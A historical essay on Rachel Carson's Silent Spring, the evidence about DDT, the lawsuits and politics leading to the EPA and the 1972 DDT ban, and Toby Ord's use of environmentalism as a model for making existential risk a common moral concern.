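# Silent Spring and early environmentalism as a model for the existential-risk field

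## What Silent Spring argued and how it was received, 1945–1964

*Silent Spring* is a 1962 book about pesticides by the American biologist and nature writer Rachel Carson. Many historians date the American environmental movement from it, and within about ten years the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and had ended nearly all use of the insecticide DDT. The philosopher Toby Ord writes on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He has taken the environmental movement as a sign that a neglected concern can become part of ordinary morality within decades, and some people now hope the same will happen with concern about the risks of advanced AI. How well Carson's case serves as a model depends partly on the evidence that already existed in 1962 and on the public's own reasons for listening to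 her.

### DDT and the food chain

A German chemist first made DDT in 1874, and in 1939 Paul Müller of Switzerland discovered that it killed insects, for which he won a Nobel Prize. In 1943 the Allied military government in Italy dusted enormous numbers of people with DDT powder to kill the lice that carry typhus, and from about 1945 civilians could use it too. DDT gained a reputation for being harmless because the people dusted in the war had shown no immediate ill effects. In Silent Spring (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), Carson called this a misunderstanding, because the powder hardly passes through skin, but DDT is usually dissolved in oil, and in that form it is toxic.

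By 1962 Americans were using some 350 million pounds of insecticides a year on nearly 90 million acres, about one acre in twenty of the 48 contiguous states. The estimate comes from the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Use of Pesticides* (1963), which President John F. Kennedy requested after Carson's work began to appear. Americans also bought more than one aerosol "bug bomb" per household each year.

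DDT is a chlorinated hydrocarbon, a compound of carbon and hydrogen in which chlorine has replaced some of the hydrogen. Stable compounds of this kind break down slowly in soil, with half-lives measured in years, so each spraying adds to what earlier ones left behind. If nine-tenths of a dose survived from one year to the next, yearly spraying would build up towards ten times a single dose. Carson cited DDT levels per acre of up to 15 pounds in potato fields and up to 113 pounds under the trees of some apple orchards.

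DDT also dissolves in fat, so an animal that swallows it stores much of it in fatty tissue. By Carson's figures, a diet containing 0.1 parts per million of DDT leads to storage of 10 to 15 parts per million. A predator that eats many of these animals keeps much of the DDT each one stored, so the concentration rises at each step up the food chain, a process called biomagnification.

Carson's clearest example was Clear Lake in California, where the authorities used DDD, a close relative of DDT, to get rid of a gnat that annoyed visitors. They carefully surveyed the lake, calculated its volume and added one part of DDD to 70 million parts of water. The gnats returned, so in 1954 they treated the lake again at one part in 50 million, or 0.02 parts per million. That winter more than a hundred western grebes, a fish-eating water bird, died. More died after another treatment in 1957. Investigators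 found no infectious disease and then analysed the birds' fat.

| Where the DDD was | Parts per million | Multiple of the level in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Lake water, highest dose | 0.02 | 1 |
| Plankton | about 5 | 250 |
| Plant-eating fish | 40–300 | 2,000–15,000 |
| Brown bullhead, a carnivorous fish (one extreme specimen) | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Western grebe, in fat | 1,600 | 80,000 |

In the Distributed Proofreaders Canada text, Carson wrote that plankton contained "about 25 times" as much DDD as the water, but her own figures give 250 times, so the error understated her case. Some of the jump from plankton to fish may reflect which tissue was measured, since the President's Science Advisory Committee described the fish values as concentrations in fat. The pattern is still clear, because plankton contained 5.3 parts per million 23 months after the treatments stopped, even though no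 DDD could be found in the water soon after the last one. The number of nesting grebes fell from more than 1,000 pairs to about 30 in 1960.

### The argument of the book

Carson opened with a fable about an American town where livestock sicken, children die and the birds fall silent. She then said that the town did not exist, though each of its misfortunes had happened somewhere. In the next chapter she called the contamination of the environment the central problem of the age, along with the possible extinction of mankind by nuclear war. That comes close to a claim about existential risk, but most of the book's evidence concerns damage that people had already seen in particular places.

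Carson's first complaint was that people sprayed pesticides indiscriminately and without finding out what else the chemicals would kill. In 1957 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced a campaign against the fire ant that would eventually cover some 20 million acres in nine southern states. State conservation departments asked for a delay until someone had studied how the chemicals, heptachlor and dieldrin, affected other animals. The USDA went ahead and treated a million acres in the first year.

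Silent Spring also described the harm to wildlife. Towns in the Midwest sprayed their elms with DDT to kill the beetle that spreads Dutch elm disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves and survived, but robins that ate the worms died. Carson then turned to people, who were eating pesticide residues in their food, mostly without knowing or having agreed to it. She presented this as a question of rights as well as health, because citizens had no protection against poisons that private persons or public officials distributed.

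Carson's argument about resistance would have held even if insecticides had harmed only insects. A spray kills the susceptible insects and leaves the few that can survive it to breed, and within a few years the population consists of their descendants. Before 1945 about a dozen species had become resistant to some insecticide; by 1960, she reported, the number was 137. The number of resistant species among malaria-carrying mosquitoes rose from 5 in 1956 to 28 in early 1960. Spraying could also kill a pest's natural enemies. In 1956 the Forest Service sprayed 885,000 acres of western forest with DDT to control the spruce budworm. The spray killed the predators of spider mites, and the mites then browned the trees across almost the whole sprayed area.

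Carson argued that experts kept recommending chemical insecticides because of money and institutional habit. Chemical companies paid for university research on insecticides, while nobody stood to make a fortune from biological control, and in 1960 only 2 per cent of the country's economic entomologists worked on it. She also accused public officials of repeating the industry's assurances. Her direct evidence is stronger about the scientists than about the officials, although she could quote the Department of Agriculture's 1952 yearbook, which recognised that insects were becoming resistant and recommended more applications or larger quantities in response.

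The last chapter describes practical alternatives to heavy insecticide use. Government scientists had bred screw-worm flies, whose larvae eat livestock alive, sterilised them with radiation and released them from aeroplanes. Wild flies that mated with the sterile ones laid infertile eggs. Releasing some 3.5 billion flies eradicated the pest from the southeastern states in 17 months. Carson cited a calculation by Edward Knipling, the entomologist behind the method, for a population of a million insects that multiplies fivefold each generation. An insecticide that kills 90 per cent of each generation leaves 125,000 insects after three generations. A chemical that sterilises 90 per cent leaves 125, because the sterile insects stay alive and mate with the fertile ones, so only one mating in a hundred produces young. She also described bacteria that poison caterpillars, scent lures, imported predators,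 and a programme in Nova Scotia's apple orchards that used small, well-timed doses of insecticide and cost growers 10 to 20 per cent of what they usually spent.

Carson held that programme up as a model, even though it sometimes included weak concentrations of DDT. She did not ask for a ban on all pesticides. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," she wrote, and she said that no responsible person would ignore insects that carry disease. She agreed with the head of the Dutch plant protection service, who advised spraying as little as possible.

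### How good the evidence was in 1962

Carson's claims about persistence, wildlife and resistance were well supported. The President's Science Advisory Committee reviewed the evidence some months later, with help from the departments she had criticised, and cited many of the same cases. Bird mortality had approached 80 per cent in areas heavily treated against Dutch elm disease, fire ants and Japanese beetles. In New Brunswick, DDT sprayed on forests at half a pound per acre had nearly wiped out a year's production of young salmon in the Miramichi River in 1954 and again in 1956. The committee counted more than 100 established pests resistant to chemicals that had once worked.

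Carson's claims about human health were weaker, and her claims about cancer were the weakest. She reported that scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found suspicious liver tumours in animals given DDT and had been unsure how to classify them, and that Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute rated DDT a carcinogen. The committee described feeding experiments in which DDT changed rats' livers but showed no evidence of causing tumours, and it said DDT had low toxicity to people. A small group of volunteers had taken up to 35 milligrams a day for months without apparent harm, though the level of DDT in their fat was more than twenty times the national average. The committee did not treat this as proof of safety, because the studies were too few and too short to predict long-term effects. The results for dieldrin were worse. Mice on a diet with 10 parts per million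 developed liver tumours at four times the normal rate.

Carson also relied on case histories from Malcolm Hargraves, a blood specialist at the Mayo Clinic, who found that almost all his leukaemia patients had been exposed to pesticides or solvents. But Hargraves had no comparison group, and most healthy people would have reported exposure too, since Americans bought more than one bug bomb per household a year. One of his patients sprayed her cellar for spiders in August and September and died of acute leukaemia soon afterwards. Carson had written a few pages earlier that leukaemia took three years to appear among Hiroshima survivors, which makes the spray an unlikely cause. She also noted that cancer accounted for 15 per cent of American deaths in 1958, up from 4 per cent in 1900. That rise is weak evidence that chemicals were to blame, because cancer's share of deaths would have grown anyway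 as far fewer people died young of infections.

In another argument, Carson seems to confuse the concentration of DDT in body fat with its concentration in food. She wrote that ordinary Americans with no special exposure already stored 5.3 to 7.4 parts per million of DDT, above the level at which liver damage may begin. But according to the committee, the 5 parts per million that damaged rats' livers was the concentration in their food. By Carson's own ratio, animals on that diet would store far more than 5 parts per million in their fat.

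### A prepared audience and a known author

Other writers had warned about pesticides before *Silent Spring*, but hardly anyone noticed. The historian Stoll (2012), in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World*, credits *Silent Spring*'s greater impact mostly to Carson herself. She had a master's degree in zoology and had worked for years as a biologist and editor for the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. Above all, she was the most popular nature writer of the 1950s, and *The Sea Around Us* had stayed on the best-seller list for a record 86 weeks. In 1945, before she was famous, she had offered *Reader's Digest* an article on the dangers of DDT, and nothing came of it. The evidence was thinner then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fame, but it suggests that a good writer with the right subject was not enough to draw attention.

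The public had also learned from recent events to fear poisons it could not see. Open-air nuclear tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and researchers in St. Louis were finding strontium 90 from the fallout in children's teeth. Carson named strontium 90 before she named any pesticide, and she compared fallout with pesticides throughout the book. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the government announced that some cranberries carried a weedkiller that caused thyroid cancer in rats, and cranberry sales collapsed. In the summer of 1962, newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, a physician at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors abroad had prescribed the drug for morning sickness, and thousands of children had been born with severe deformities.

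Landowners on Long Island had gone to court to stop planes from spraying their property with DDT, and lost. In January 1958 Olga Owens Huckins, a friend of Carson's in Massachusetts, wrote to a Boston newspaper about the birds that had died around her home after planes sprayed for mosquitoes. Carson said this letter made her realise she must write Silent Spring. She could draw on aggrieved citizens and worried government biologists before the book had any readers.

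### The reception

*The New Yorker* printed a condensed version of *Silent Spring* in three consecutive issues, the first dated 16 June 1962. Carson spoke of "a tidal wave of letters" to Congress, newspapers and government agencies. At a press conference on 29 August, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he had told officials to look more closely at pesticides. He said they already were and mentioned "Miss Carson's book". Houghton Mifflin published the full book on 27 September. It had sold more than a million copies by Carson's death in April 1964, according to the Library of America (2018).

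The chemical industry began fighting *Silent Spring* before it was published. Velsicol, which made chlordane and heptachlor, threatened Houghton Mifflin with a libel suit and warned *Audubon* magazine against printing excerpts. Another company threatened *The New Yorker*, whose editor replied that the articles had been checked and invited it to sue, but no one sued. Carson had expected trouble and prepared for it. Specialists had read her chapters, lawyers had reviewed the manuscript line by line, and she had insisted on libel insurance.

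The industry's trade association, the National Agricultural Chemicals Association, paid for advertisements, pamphlets and letters to editors. Stoll puts the cost at $25,000, while an encyclopedia's introduction to *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer* (Lee, 1962), a *New York Times* report on the dispute, puts it at over $250,000. Monsanto circulated a parody in which a country without pesticides succumbs to famine and disease. Some critics attacked Carson personally, calling her hysterical or hinting at communist sympathies. The more serious complaint was that she had left out the benefits of pesticides. She did report some, including the defeat of typhus in Italy, but usually before explaining how resistance had undone them.

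The publicity probably helped Carson. On 3 April 1963 the television network CBS broadcast a documentary on Silent Spring to an estimated ten to fifteen million people. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist with the manufacturer American Cyanamid, told viewers that following Carson would mean a return to the Dark Ages. Carson, who was hiding advanced breast cancer from the public, read from her book and came across as the calmer of the two. The next day Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut announced hearings on pollution, including pesticides.

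### The advisory report of May 1963

On 15 May 1963, Kennedy released the report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. Carson and the press took it as a vindication, and on regulation it largely was one. The committee found that officials had better grounds for judging whether pesticides worked than whether they were safe. The FDA had set legal limits for residues of dieldrin, aldrin, heptachlor and chlordane in food, although nobody had established a dose that left animals unharmed. When the Department of Agriculture refused to register a product, the manufacturer could demand registration "under protest", and the law obliged the department to grant it. Buyers could not tell such a product from an approved one. In 1962 the federal government spent about $20 million on pest control programmes and set aside nothing to study their effects on the surrounding environment.

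The committee recommended that the government:

- measure residues in people, wildlife, food, air, water and soil;
- review the existing residue limits, starting with seven chemicals whose data most needed it;
- restrict or refuse a use wherever there was "reasonable doubt" about its safety;
- abolish registration under protest and extend the pesticide law to protect fish and wildlife;
- pay for more research on selective, short-lived and non-chemical methods;
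- teach the public about both the dangers and the value of pesticides.

The committee was blunter than Carson had been about long-lasting chemicals such as DDT. "Elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal," it wrote, and it suggested that federal agencies start by restricting their wide-scale use except against carriers of disease. It also insisted that the country must keep using pesticides, which it credited with much of the gain in food production and the retreat of malaria and typhus. It acknowledged that people had generally been unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until Carson's book came out.

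Kennedy told the responsible agencies to carry out the recommendations and draft the legislation this required. Ribicoff's hearings opened the next day, and Carson testified on 4 June. She died on 14 April 1964, aged 56. DDT was still on sale, and the government did not cancel most of its remaining uses until 1972.

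## From the book to the EPA and the DDT ban, 1964–1972, and what followed

In 1964 Congress acted on one of the 1963 committee's recommendations. It abolished registration under protest and gave the Department of Agriculture a procedure for cancelling a pesticide's registration, which ends its lawful sale for the uses named. The department was slow to use this power against DDT. The first federal pesticide law, passed in 1910, had required it only to protect farmers from fraudulent products, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Reducing Pesticide Risks*, and harm to wildlife was barely a consideration. The department cut its own DDT spraying from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967, but it did not start cancelling other people's uses until November 1967, after DDT's opponents had gone to court.

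### Scientists in court

In 1966 Victor Yannacone, a lawyer on Long Island, sued the Suffolk County Mosquito Control Commission to stop it spraying DDT. Local scientists and naturalists supplied evidence that ospreys in the area were raising few young and that unhatched eggs contained a lot of DDT. The head of the county's mosquito control board ate some of the pesticide in public to prove it was safe. Yannacone (1967) wrote in *Using Courts of Equity to Protect Our Environment* that the real defenders of DDT were New York State's departments of agriculture and health and its college of agriculture, not the county.

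The court threw the case out, but the county stopped using DDT anyway. "We won while losing," one of the campaigners recalled in *Remembering pioneer Charles Wurster*, published by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). Ten of them had incorporated EDF in 1967, with no office, staff or members. In a prospectus from about 1970, quoted by Stony Brook University, which keeps the group's archive, EDF claimed that scientific knowledge influences policy far more as courtroom testimony than in journals or advisory reports. EDF had an obvious interest in saying so, but the record supports the claim. Between 1963 and 1969, four government panels recommended phasing out DDT, according to the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), and officials could accept each recommendation without acting on it. The Washington Post (2023) likewise dates the movement's turning point to when lawsuits were combined with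 public pressure, since *Silent Spring* had brought it popular support but few changes in policy.

EDF's next big opportunity came in Wisconsin, where state law let citizens ask an agency for a formal ruling. A local conservation group asked the Department of Natural Resources to decide whether DDT was a water pollutant. The hearing in Madison ran, with breaks, from December 1968 to May 1969. Scientists testified about residues and failing bird populations, and Yannacone cross-examined the chemical industry's witnesses. The examiner ruled in 1970 that DDT polluted the state's waters. Wisconsin became one of eight states to outlaw DDT except in emergencies.

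### Why the eggs broke

Carson had reported that eagles were raising few young, but in 1962 nobody knew that their eggshells were getting thinner. The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe discovered the thinning while studying peregrine falcons, whose numbers had collapsed. He kept finding broken eggs in their nests. Collectors had been blowing out eggs and keeping the shells for generations, so Ratcliffe could compare old shells with new ones. He divided each shell's weight by the egg's length times its breadth, which gave him an index of thickness without damaging the shell. In a 1967 paper in *Nature*, he reported that the index for British peregrines had dropped by about 19 per cent, starting suddenly around 1947, just after DDT came into general use.

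Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson of the University of Wisconsin found the same pattern in American collections. In 1968 they reported that the eggshells of three declining species of birds of prey had thinned by 19 per cent or more, again starting in 1947. They also collected fresh herring gull eggs from five states and found that those with more residue had thinner shells. This made coincidence less likely, although many other chemicals had come into use in the 1940s.

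Feeding experiments could separate the effect of DDT from other possible causes. At the federal wildlife research centre at Patuxent, Maryland, Robert Heath and his colleagues gave some mallards clean feed and others feed containing 10 or 40 parts per million of DDE, the compound that DDT mostly turns into inside an animal. The ducks on the higher dose laid eggs with shells more than 10 per cent thinner than normal, and many more of their eggs cracked. Captive kestrels fed 10 parts per million of DDE, measured in dry food, laid eggs with shells about 10 per cent thinner.

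DDT's makers and users objected that the doses were too high and the captive birds under too much stress to show what happened in the wild. That is a reasonable complaint about any one experiment, but the museum shells showed when the thinning began, the field studies related thickness to residues, and the experiments showed that DDE alone could thin shells. Later research found a mechanism, in which DDE blocks an enzyme that moves calcium in the gland where the shell forms. The EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review that Congress had demanded, reported that no other chemical was known to thin shells as much.

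### 1969 and Earth Day

Two accidents in 1969 did more than any pesticide to get pollution onto the front pages. On 28 January a Union Oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, leaking around three million gallons of oil into the sea. Television viewers saw volunteers trying to clean dying birds. On 22 June an oil slick caught fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio. Firefighters put it out in about half an hour, and it did about $50,000 of damage, mostly to railway bridges.

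Political scientists call a disaster like this a focusing event, because it is sudden and visible and moves an issue up the political agenda. The Cuyahoga had burned about a dozen times before, and a fire in 1952 did more than a million dollars' worth of damage but drew little national attention. When *Time* covered the 1969 fire, it printed a photograph of the 1952 fire. The later fire drew more attention because the public had become more concerned about pollution. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who picked air and water pollution as one of three problems most deserving the government's attention rose from 17 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1970.

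Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat who had already introduced a bill to ban DDT, visited Santa Barbara that summer. He came away with the idea of a national teach-in on the environment, modelled on the campus protests against the Vietnam War. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. The United Auto Workers helped to pay for it. Nelson's small national office left the planning to local organisers, who could focus on whatever problems bothered people locally.

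President Richard Nixon, a Republican, had shown little earlier interest in the environment, but polls showed that voters cared about it. His likeliest opponent in 1972 was Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on air and water pollution. On 1 January 1970 Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, largely the work of another Democratic rival, Henry Jackson, and in February he sent Congress his own pollution programme. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader's researchers were also attacking Muskie as too soft on industry, and he responded with a far stricter clean air bill, which required a 90 per cent cut in the main pollutants from new cars within about five years. The Senate passed it 73 to 0, and Nixon signed the final version on 31 December. The movement benefited because each side could gain by proposing stronger measures than the other, an advantage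 it lost once the parties split over the environment.

### An agency built from existing offices

The Environmental Protection Agency came out of this competition, though Congress never passed a law creating it. At the time, presidents could reorganise the executive branch by sending Congress a plan, which took effect unless either house voted it down within 60 days. Nixon sent Reorganization Plan No. 3 on 9 July 1970, neither house rejected it, and the EPA opened on 2 December with almost 6,000 staff, nearly all transferred from other parts of the government.

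- The Department of the Interior gave up its water pollution agency and some of its pesticide research.
- The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare gave up its offices for air pollution, solid waste and drinking water, and the power to set limits on pesticide residues in food.
- The Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Radiation Council gave up the setting of environmental radiation standards.
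- The Department of Agriculture gave up the registration of pesticides.

The last of these transfers mattered most for DDT. Carson had complained that the department that promoted chemical farming also judged the safety of the chemicals. The plan gave that judgement to an agency with no farming constituency, but left the pesticide law unchanged. William Ruckelshaus, a lawyer from the Justice Department, became the EPA's first administrator and inherited a lawsuit over DDT.

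### The DDT case

EDF and three other environmental groups had petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture on 31 October 1969 to start cancelling every registration of DDT and to suspend its use in the meantime. Cancellation was slow, because a manufacturer could demand a scientific committee and a public hearing and keep selling until both had finished. Suspension stopped sales at once, but it required an "imminent hazard". The Secretary began cancelling some uses, including those on shade trees, tobacco and around the home, and asked for comments about others. He ignored the request for suspension. In May 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington treated his silence as a refusal it could review.

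In the decisive ruling, on 7 January 1971, Chief Judge Bazelon (1971) held in *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated v. William D. Ruckelshaus* that the government must issue cancellation notices whenever it finds a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety. The manufacturer must then prove the product safe. The Secretary had already admitted that DDT's safety needed more study, so the court ordered him to hold that study in public. Bazelon reasoned that an official who waited for certainty would hold too few hearings, too late. He based this reading of the law largely on the history of the 1964 amendment. Because that amendment followed advice in the 1963 report that Carson's articles had prompted, the ruling is the clearest link between the book and the ban.

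Pesticide regulation had moved to the EPA by then, and on 15 January Ruckelshaus issued notices for all the remaining uses. But he twice refused to suspend those uses, and DDT stayed on sale. A hearing opened in August 1971 at the request of 31 companies that made or sold DDT products. It lasted seven months, with 125 expert witnesses and a transcript of 9,312 pages.

The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended in April 1972 that nearly all the contested uses continue. He concluded that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and that the uses at issue did not harm fish or birds. Defenders of DDT still quote those lines. In *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT*, Easter (2020) went back to the typescript and found that Sweeney had also accepted that DDT builds up in food chains and can harm fish when it gets into water. Sweeney thought cotton growers should use less of it once they had good replacements,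 but he judged that its usefulness outweighed the damage.

Ruckelshaus reviewed the case himself and overruled Sweeney on 14 June 1972. He called DDT "an uncontrollable, durable chemical that persists in the aquatic and terrestrial environments". He thought careful spraying could not solve the problem because DDT also washes off fields with the soil and evaporates into the air. He found that DDE thins eggshells, and he took the tumours in mice as a warning that DDT might cause cancer in people. He weighed these risks against a benefit he considered small, since most DDT was used on cotton, cotton pests were becoming resistant, and growers could use methyl parathion instead.

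Methyl parathion breaks down quickly, but it is far more poisonous than DDT to the person who sprays it. Ruckelshaus therefore delayed the ban until 31 December 1972 so that the government could train farmers to handle the substitutes. The order protected wildlife partly by putting farm workers at immediate risk.

The ban still let public health officials use DDT against disease and quarantine officers use it against imported pests. It also gave growers of a few minor crops extra time and let manufacturers keep exporting DDT. The EPA cancelled the last farm registrations in April 1973 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use*, 1973), but later allowed emergency spraying against a weevil on peas and a moth in north-western forests.

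Both sides appealed, the industry because the ban went too far and EDF because it still allowed some uses. In December 1973 the appeals court upheld the order (*Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*; Wilkey, 1973). Wilkey noted that Sweeney was a specialist in coal mine accidents with no particular expertise on pesticides, but also that the same conflicting evidence might have supported the opposite decision. The court asked only whether a reasonable person could have reached Ruckelshaus's conclusion. Under that standard, a different administrator, or one still working for the Department of Agriculture, could lawfully have continued to allow DDT on cotton.

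Figures in the EPA's 1975 review show that American farmers had already cut most of their DDT use by the time of the ban.

| Year | US use (million pounds) | Exports (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| 1960 | 70.1 | 86.6 |
| 1961 | 64.1 | 103.7 |
| 1962 | 67.2 | 106.9 |
| 1963 | 61.2 | 113.8 |
| 1964 | 50.5 | 77.2 |
| 1965 | 53.0 | 90.4 |
| 1966 | 46.7 | 90.9 |
| 1967 | 40.3 | 81.8 |
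| 1968 | 32.8 | 109.1 |
| 1969 | 30.3 | 82.1 |
| 1970 | 25.5 | 69.6 |
| 1971 | 18.0 | 45.1 |
| 1972 | 22.0 | 35.4 |

DDT use fell by about 77 per cent between 1959 and 1971. The fall may have been larger, since the EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) put use in 1971 at only 13 million pounds. The agency's reasons for the decline included resistant insects, better alternatives, public concern and earlier restrictions, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed. Manufacturers had also lost interest. Thirteen American companies made DDT in the early 1950s, but only Montrose still made it by the time of the hearing.

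DDT's users were already abandoning it, which made the ban, the movement's most famous victory, much easier to win. Easter, drawing on the EPA's review, puts the ban's cost at $7.75 million a year for cotton growers and 2.2 cents each for consumers. Cotton yields in the Southeast, where growers had relied most on DDT, were no lower in 1973 and 1974 than just before the ban.

### How much the book caused

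The historian Douglas Brinkley gives Carson a central place in *Silent Spring Revolution* (2022). He follows her influence through the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations and treats the environmental laws of the period as parts of one awakening, which she did much to start. Politicians and officials also matter in his account, especially Stewart Udall, the Interior Secretary who championed her.

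Chad Montrie, also a historian, rejects that starting point in *The Myth of Silent Spring* (2018). He argues that American environmentalism grew out of industrialisation and began generations before Carson, among people who lived and worked with the pollution. Factory workers and miners fought against foul air and water long before 1962. The United Auto Workers campaigned against pollution in the 1960s, and Cesar Chavez's farm workers' union bargained with grape growers for limits on DDT and other pesticides before the federal ban. Montrie says that starting the story with a best-selling author leaves these people out.

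Montrie is more convincing about the movement as a whole. Congress passed its first water pollution law in 1948 and its first air pollution law in 1955. Neither the Santa Barbara spill nor the Cuyahoga fire had anything to do with pesticides, and people in Cleveland knew their river was filthy without reading Silent Spring. Some of those who marched on Earth Day had surely read Carson, but there is no good way to tell how many would have stayed home if they hadn't.

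The case for Carson's influence is stronger on DDT. Ruckelshaus traced the public's concern to *Silent Spring* in his opinion on the ban, and the 1964 amendment gave EDF the law it needed. But she may have brought the ban forward rather than made it possible. DDT use had already fallen by 15 per cent from its peak when the book came out, Long Islanders had sued over DDT in the 1950s, and Ratcliffe would have had reason to study peregrines without the book. Without Carson, the United States would probably still have restricted DDT, perhaps several years later and with much less public attention. Anyone hoping to repeat her success can learn at least as much from the ten years after the book as from the book itself. In those years, campaigners had a law they could enforce in court, new evidence about a specific harm, and politicians competing to lead on the issue.

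### The birds recover

Bald eagles made the most visible recovery. In 1963 observers found fewer than 500 nesting pairs in the 48 contiguous states, and by 1997 the number had risen about tenfold, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* (1997). The US Fish and Wildlife Service counted 9,789 pairs when it took the eagle off the list of threatened species in 2007. In 2021 it estimated more than 71,000 occupied nesting territories, though part of the increase since 2007 comes from a change in method.

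Other measures besides the ban helped the birds recover. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protected nesting sites, several states released young eagles, and peregrines needed a large captive breeding programme to return to the eastern states. But some of the early evidence points to DDT in particular. In the EPA's 1975 review, the ospreys that scientists were watching off Long Island had gone from raising 4 young a year to 26 as their DDE residues fell, and eggshells were getting thicker again. Migratory songbirds sampled in Florida had 17.8 parts per million of DDT in their fat in 1969 and 2.1 in 1973. That fall began before the ban, so the decline in use during the 1960s was part of the cause. The average in human fat also fell, from nearly 8 parts per million in 1971 to 5.9 in 1973, according to the EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975).

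### Did the ban cost lives to malaria?

Carson's harshest critics say that the ban on DDT let malaria kill millions of people in poor countries. Similar worries predate the ban. *DDT, Health, and Environment*, a defence of the insecticide from the period, cites a 1969 meeting in Nepal where delegates from eleven tropical countries, with a combined population of more than 700 million, asked to keep using it.

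This charge is wrong when made against the 1972 order, which allowed exports and did not cover other governments' disease control. The EPA had said in 1971, "This Agency will not presume to regulate the felt necessities of other countries." The order also kept DDT available for public health emergencies in the United States, although the country no longer had malaria of its own to fight.

The worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria was also in trouble before the ban. In 1969, the World Health Organization (WHO) gave up eradication as an immediate goal for every country because of its cost, weak health services and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. In Sri Lanka, spraying had helped cut malaria from nearly three million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped spraying because it thought the disease was beaten, and in 1969 the country had more than half a million cases.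 It went back to DDT, but the mosquitoes became resistant and it later switched to malathion.

Farmers had helped to breed that resistance by spraying DDT on crops, as Carson had warned. Easter's conclusion that Ruckelshaus and Carson may have saved millions of lives by ending DDT's use on American cotton is hard to believe, because the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Asia and Africa did not breed in American fields, and farmers abroad could go on spraying. Restrictions on farm use in those countries may well have helped, but the American order could have been only an indirect cause of them.

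The critics have a stronger case against the hostility towards DDT that followed the order than against the order itself. Aid agencies became reluctant to pay for DDT spraying, and in the late 1990s some environmental groups wanted a treaty to set a date for ending all use. In 1996 South Africa replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another class of insecticides. A species of mosquito that resisted pyrethroids soon returned, and malaria rose to more than 60,000 cases in 2000. The government brought DDT back that year and cases fell steeply, although it also introduced a better drug at about the same time.

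The Stockholm Convention of 2001 ended the use of DDT in farming among its members, but it lets them spray against insects that carry disease if they follow WHO guidance and have no suitable local alternative. In 2006 WHO backed spraying DDT on the inside walls of houses, where it kills mosquitoes that come indoors to bite and very little of it reaches birds or rivers. Carson and the 1963 committee had also made an exception for disease control. Some of the people who later campaigned in her name wanted tighter restrictions, and any malaria deaths caused by a lack of DDT are due mainly to their campaigns.

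## Toby Ord's comparison in The Precipice, 2020

Ord (2020) is interested in the history of environmentalism because it shows how quickly people's ideas of right and wrong can change. In *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and he thinks humanity will probably avoid one only if protecting its future becomes a central moral concern. Environmentalism is part of his evidence that this could happen.

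### What Ord claimed

On page 18 of the British edition, Ord writes that in the last sixty years people have added the environment and the welfare of animals to their "standard picture of morality". The remark comes in a short account of moral progress, just after he mentions the rights of women, children, the poor and minorities. Ord adds that reformers and activists had to fight for these changes, which did not simply follow from prosperity. He doesn't discuss Carson, the lawsuits or the politics of 1970 there, or explain how a movement wins.

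In a talk published in April 2020, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord said that environmental destruction went "almost unnoticed until the 1960s". That is too strong, because people had fought over foul air and dirty water long before then. But few people had seen these as parts of one problem. The old conservation groups looked after wildlife and wilderness, while groups like Stamp Out Smog in Los Angeles worked only on air pollution. According to *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, commentators did not speak of "the environmental movement" until shortly before Earth Day.

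Existential risk also got its name late. For most of the Cold War, people discussed the end of humanity in terms of nuclear war. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed other possible causes of extinction in 1996. In 2002 Nick Bostrom, later Ord's colleague at Oxford, grouped extinction with permanent collapse and permanent tyranny under the name "existential risks."

Ord discussed the comparison most fully in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Arden Koehler asked why anyone should expect existential risk to fall when it had been rising. Ord replied that the moral arguments for reducing it were strong and had received little attention. He said environmentalism and animal welfare had also been outside common-sense morality, but now many people judge each other by whether they recycle or eat meat. He thought there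 was "a good chance" that concern for humanity's survival would become part of common-sense morality too. He also recalled that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the environmental movement's start, though the American equivalent was the head of the EPA.

### The reviewer's comparison with Silent Spring

The best-known comparison between the two books comes from Hazel (2020), not Ord. Her review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, ended by suggesting that *The Precipice* "may be the Silent Spring that the futurists have been waiting for". She was writing two months after the book came out, about its effect on a reader.

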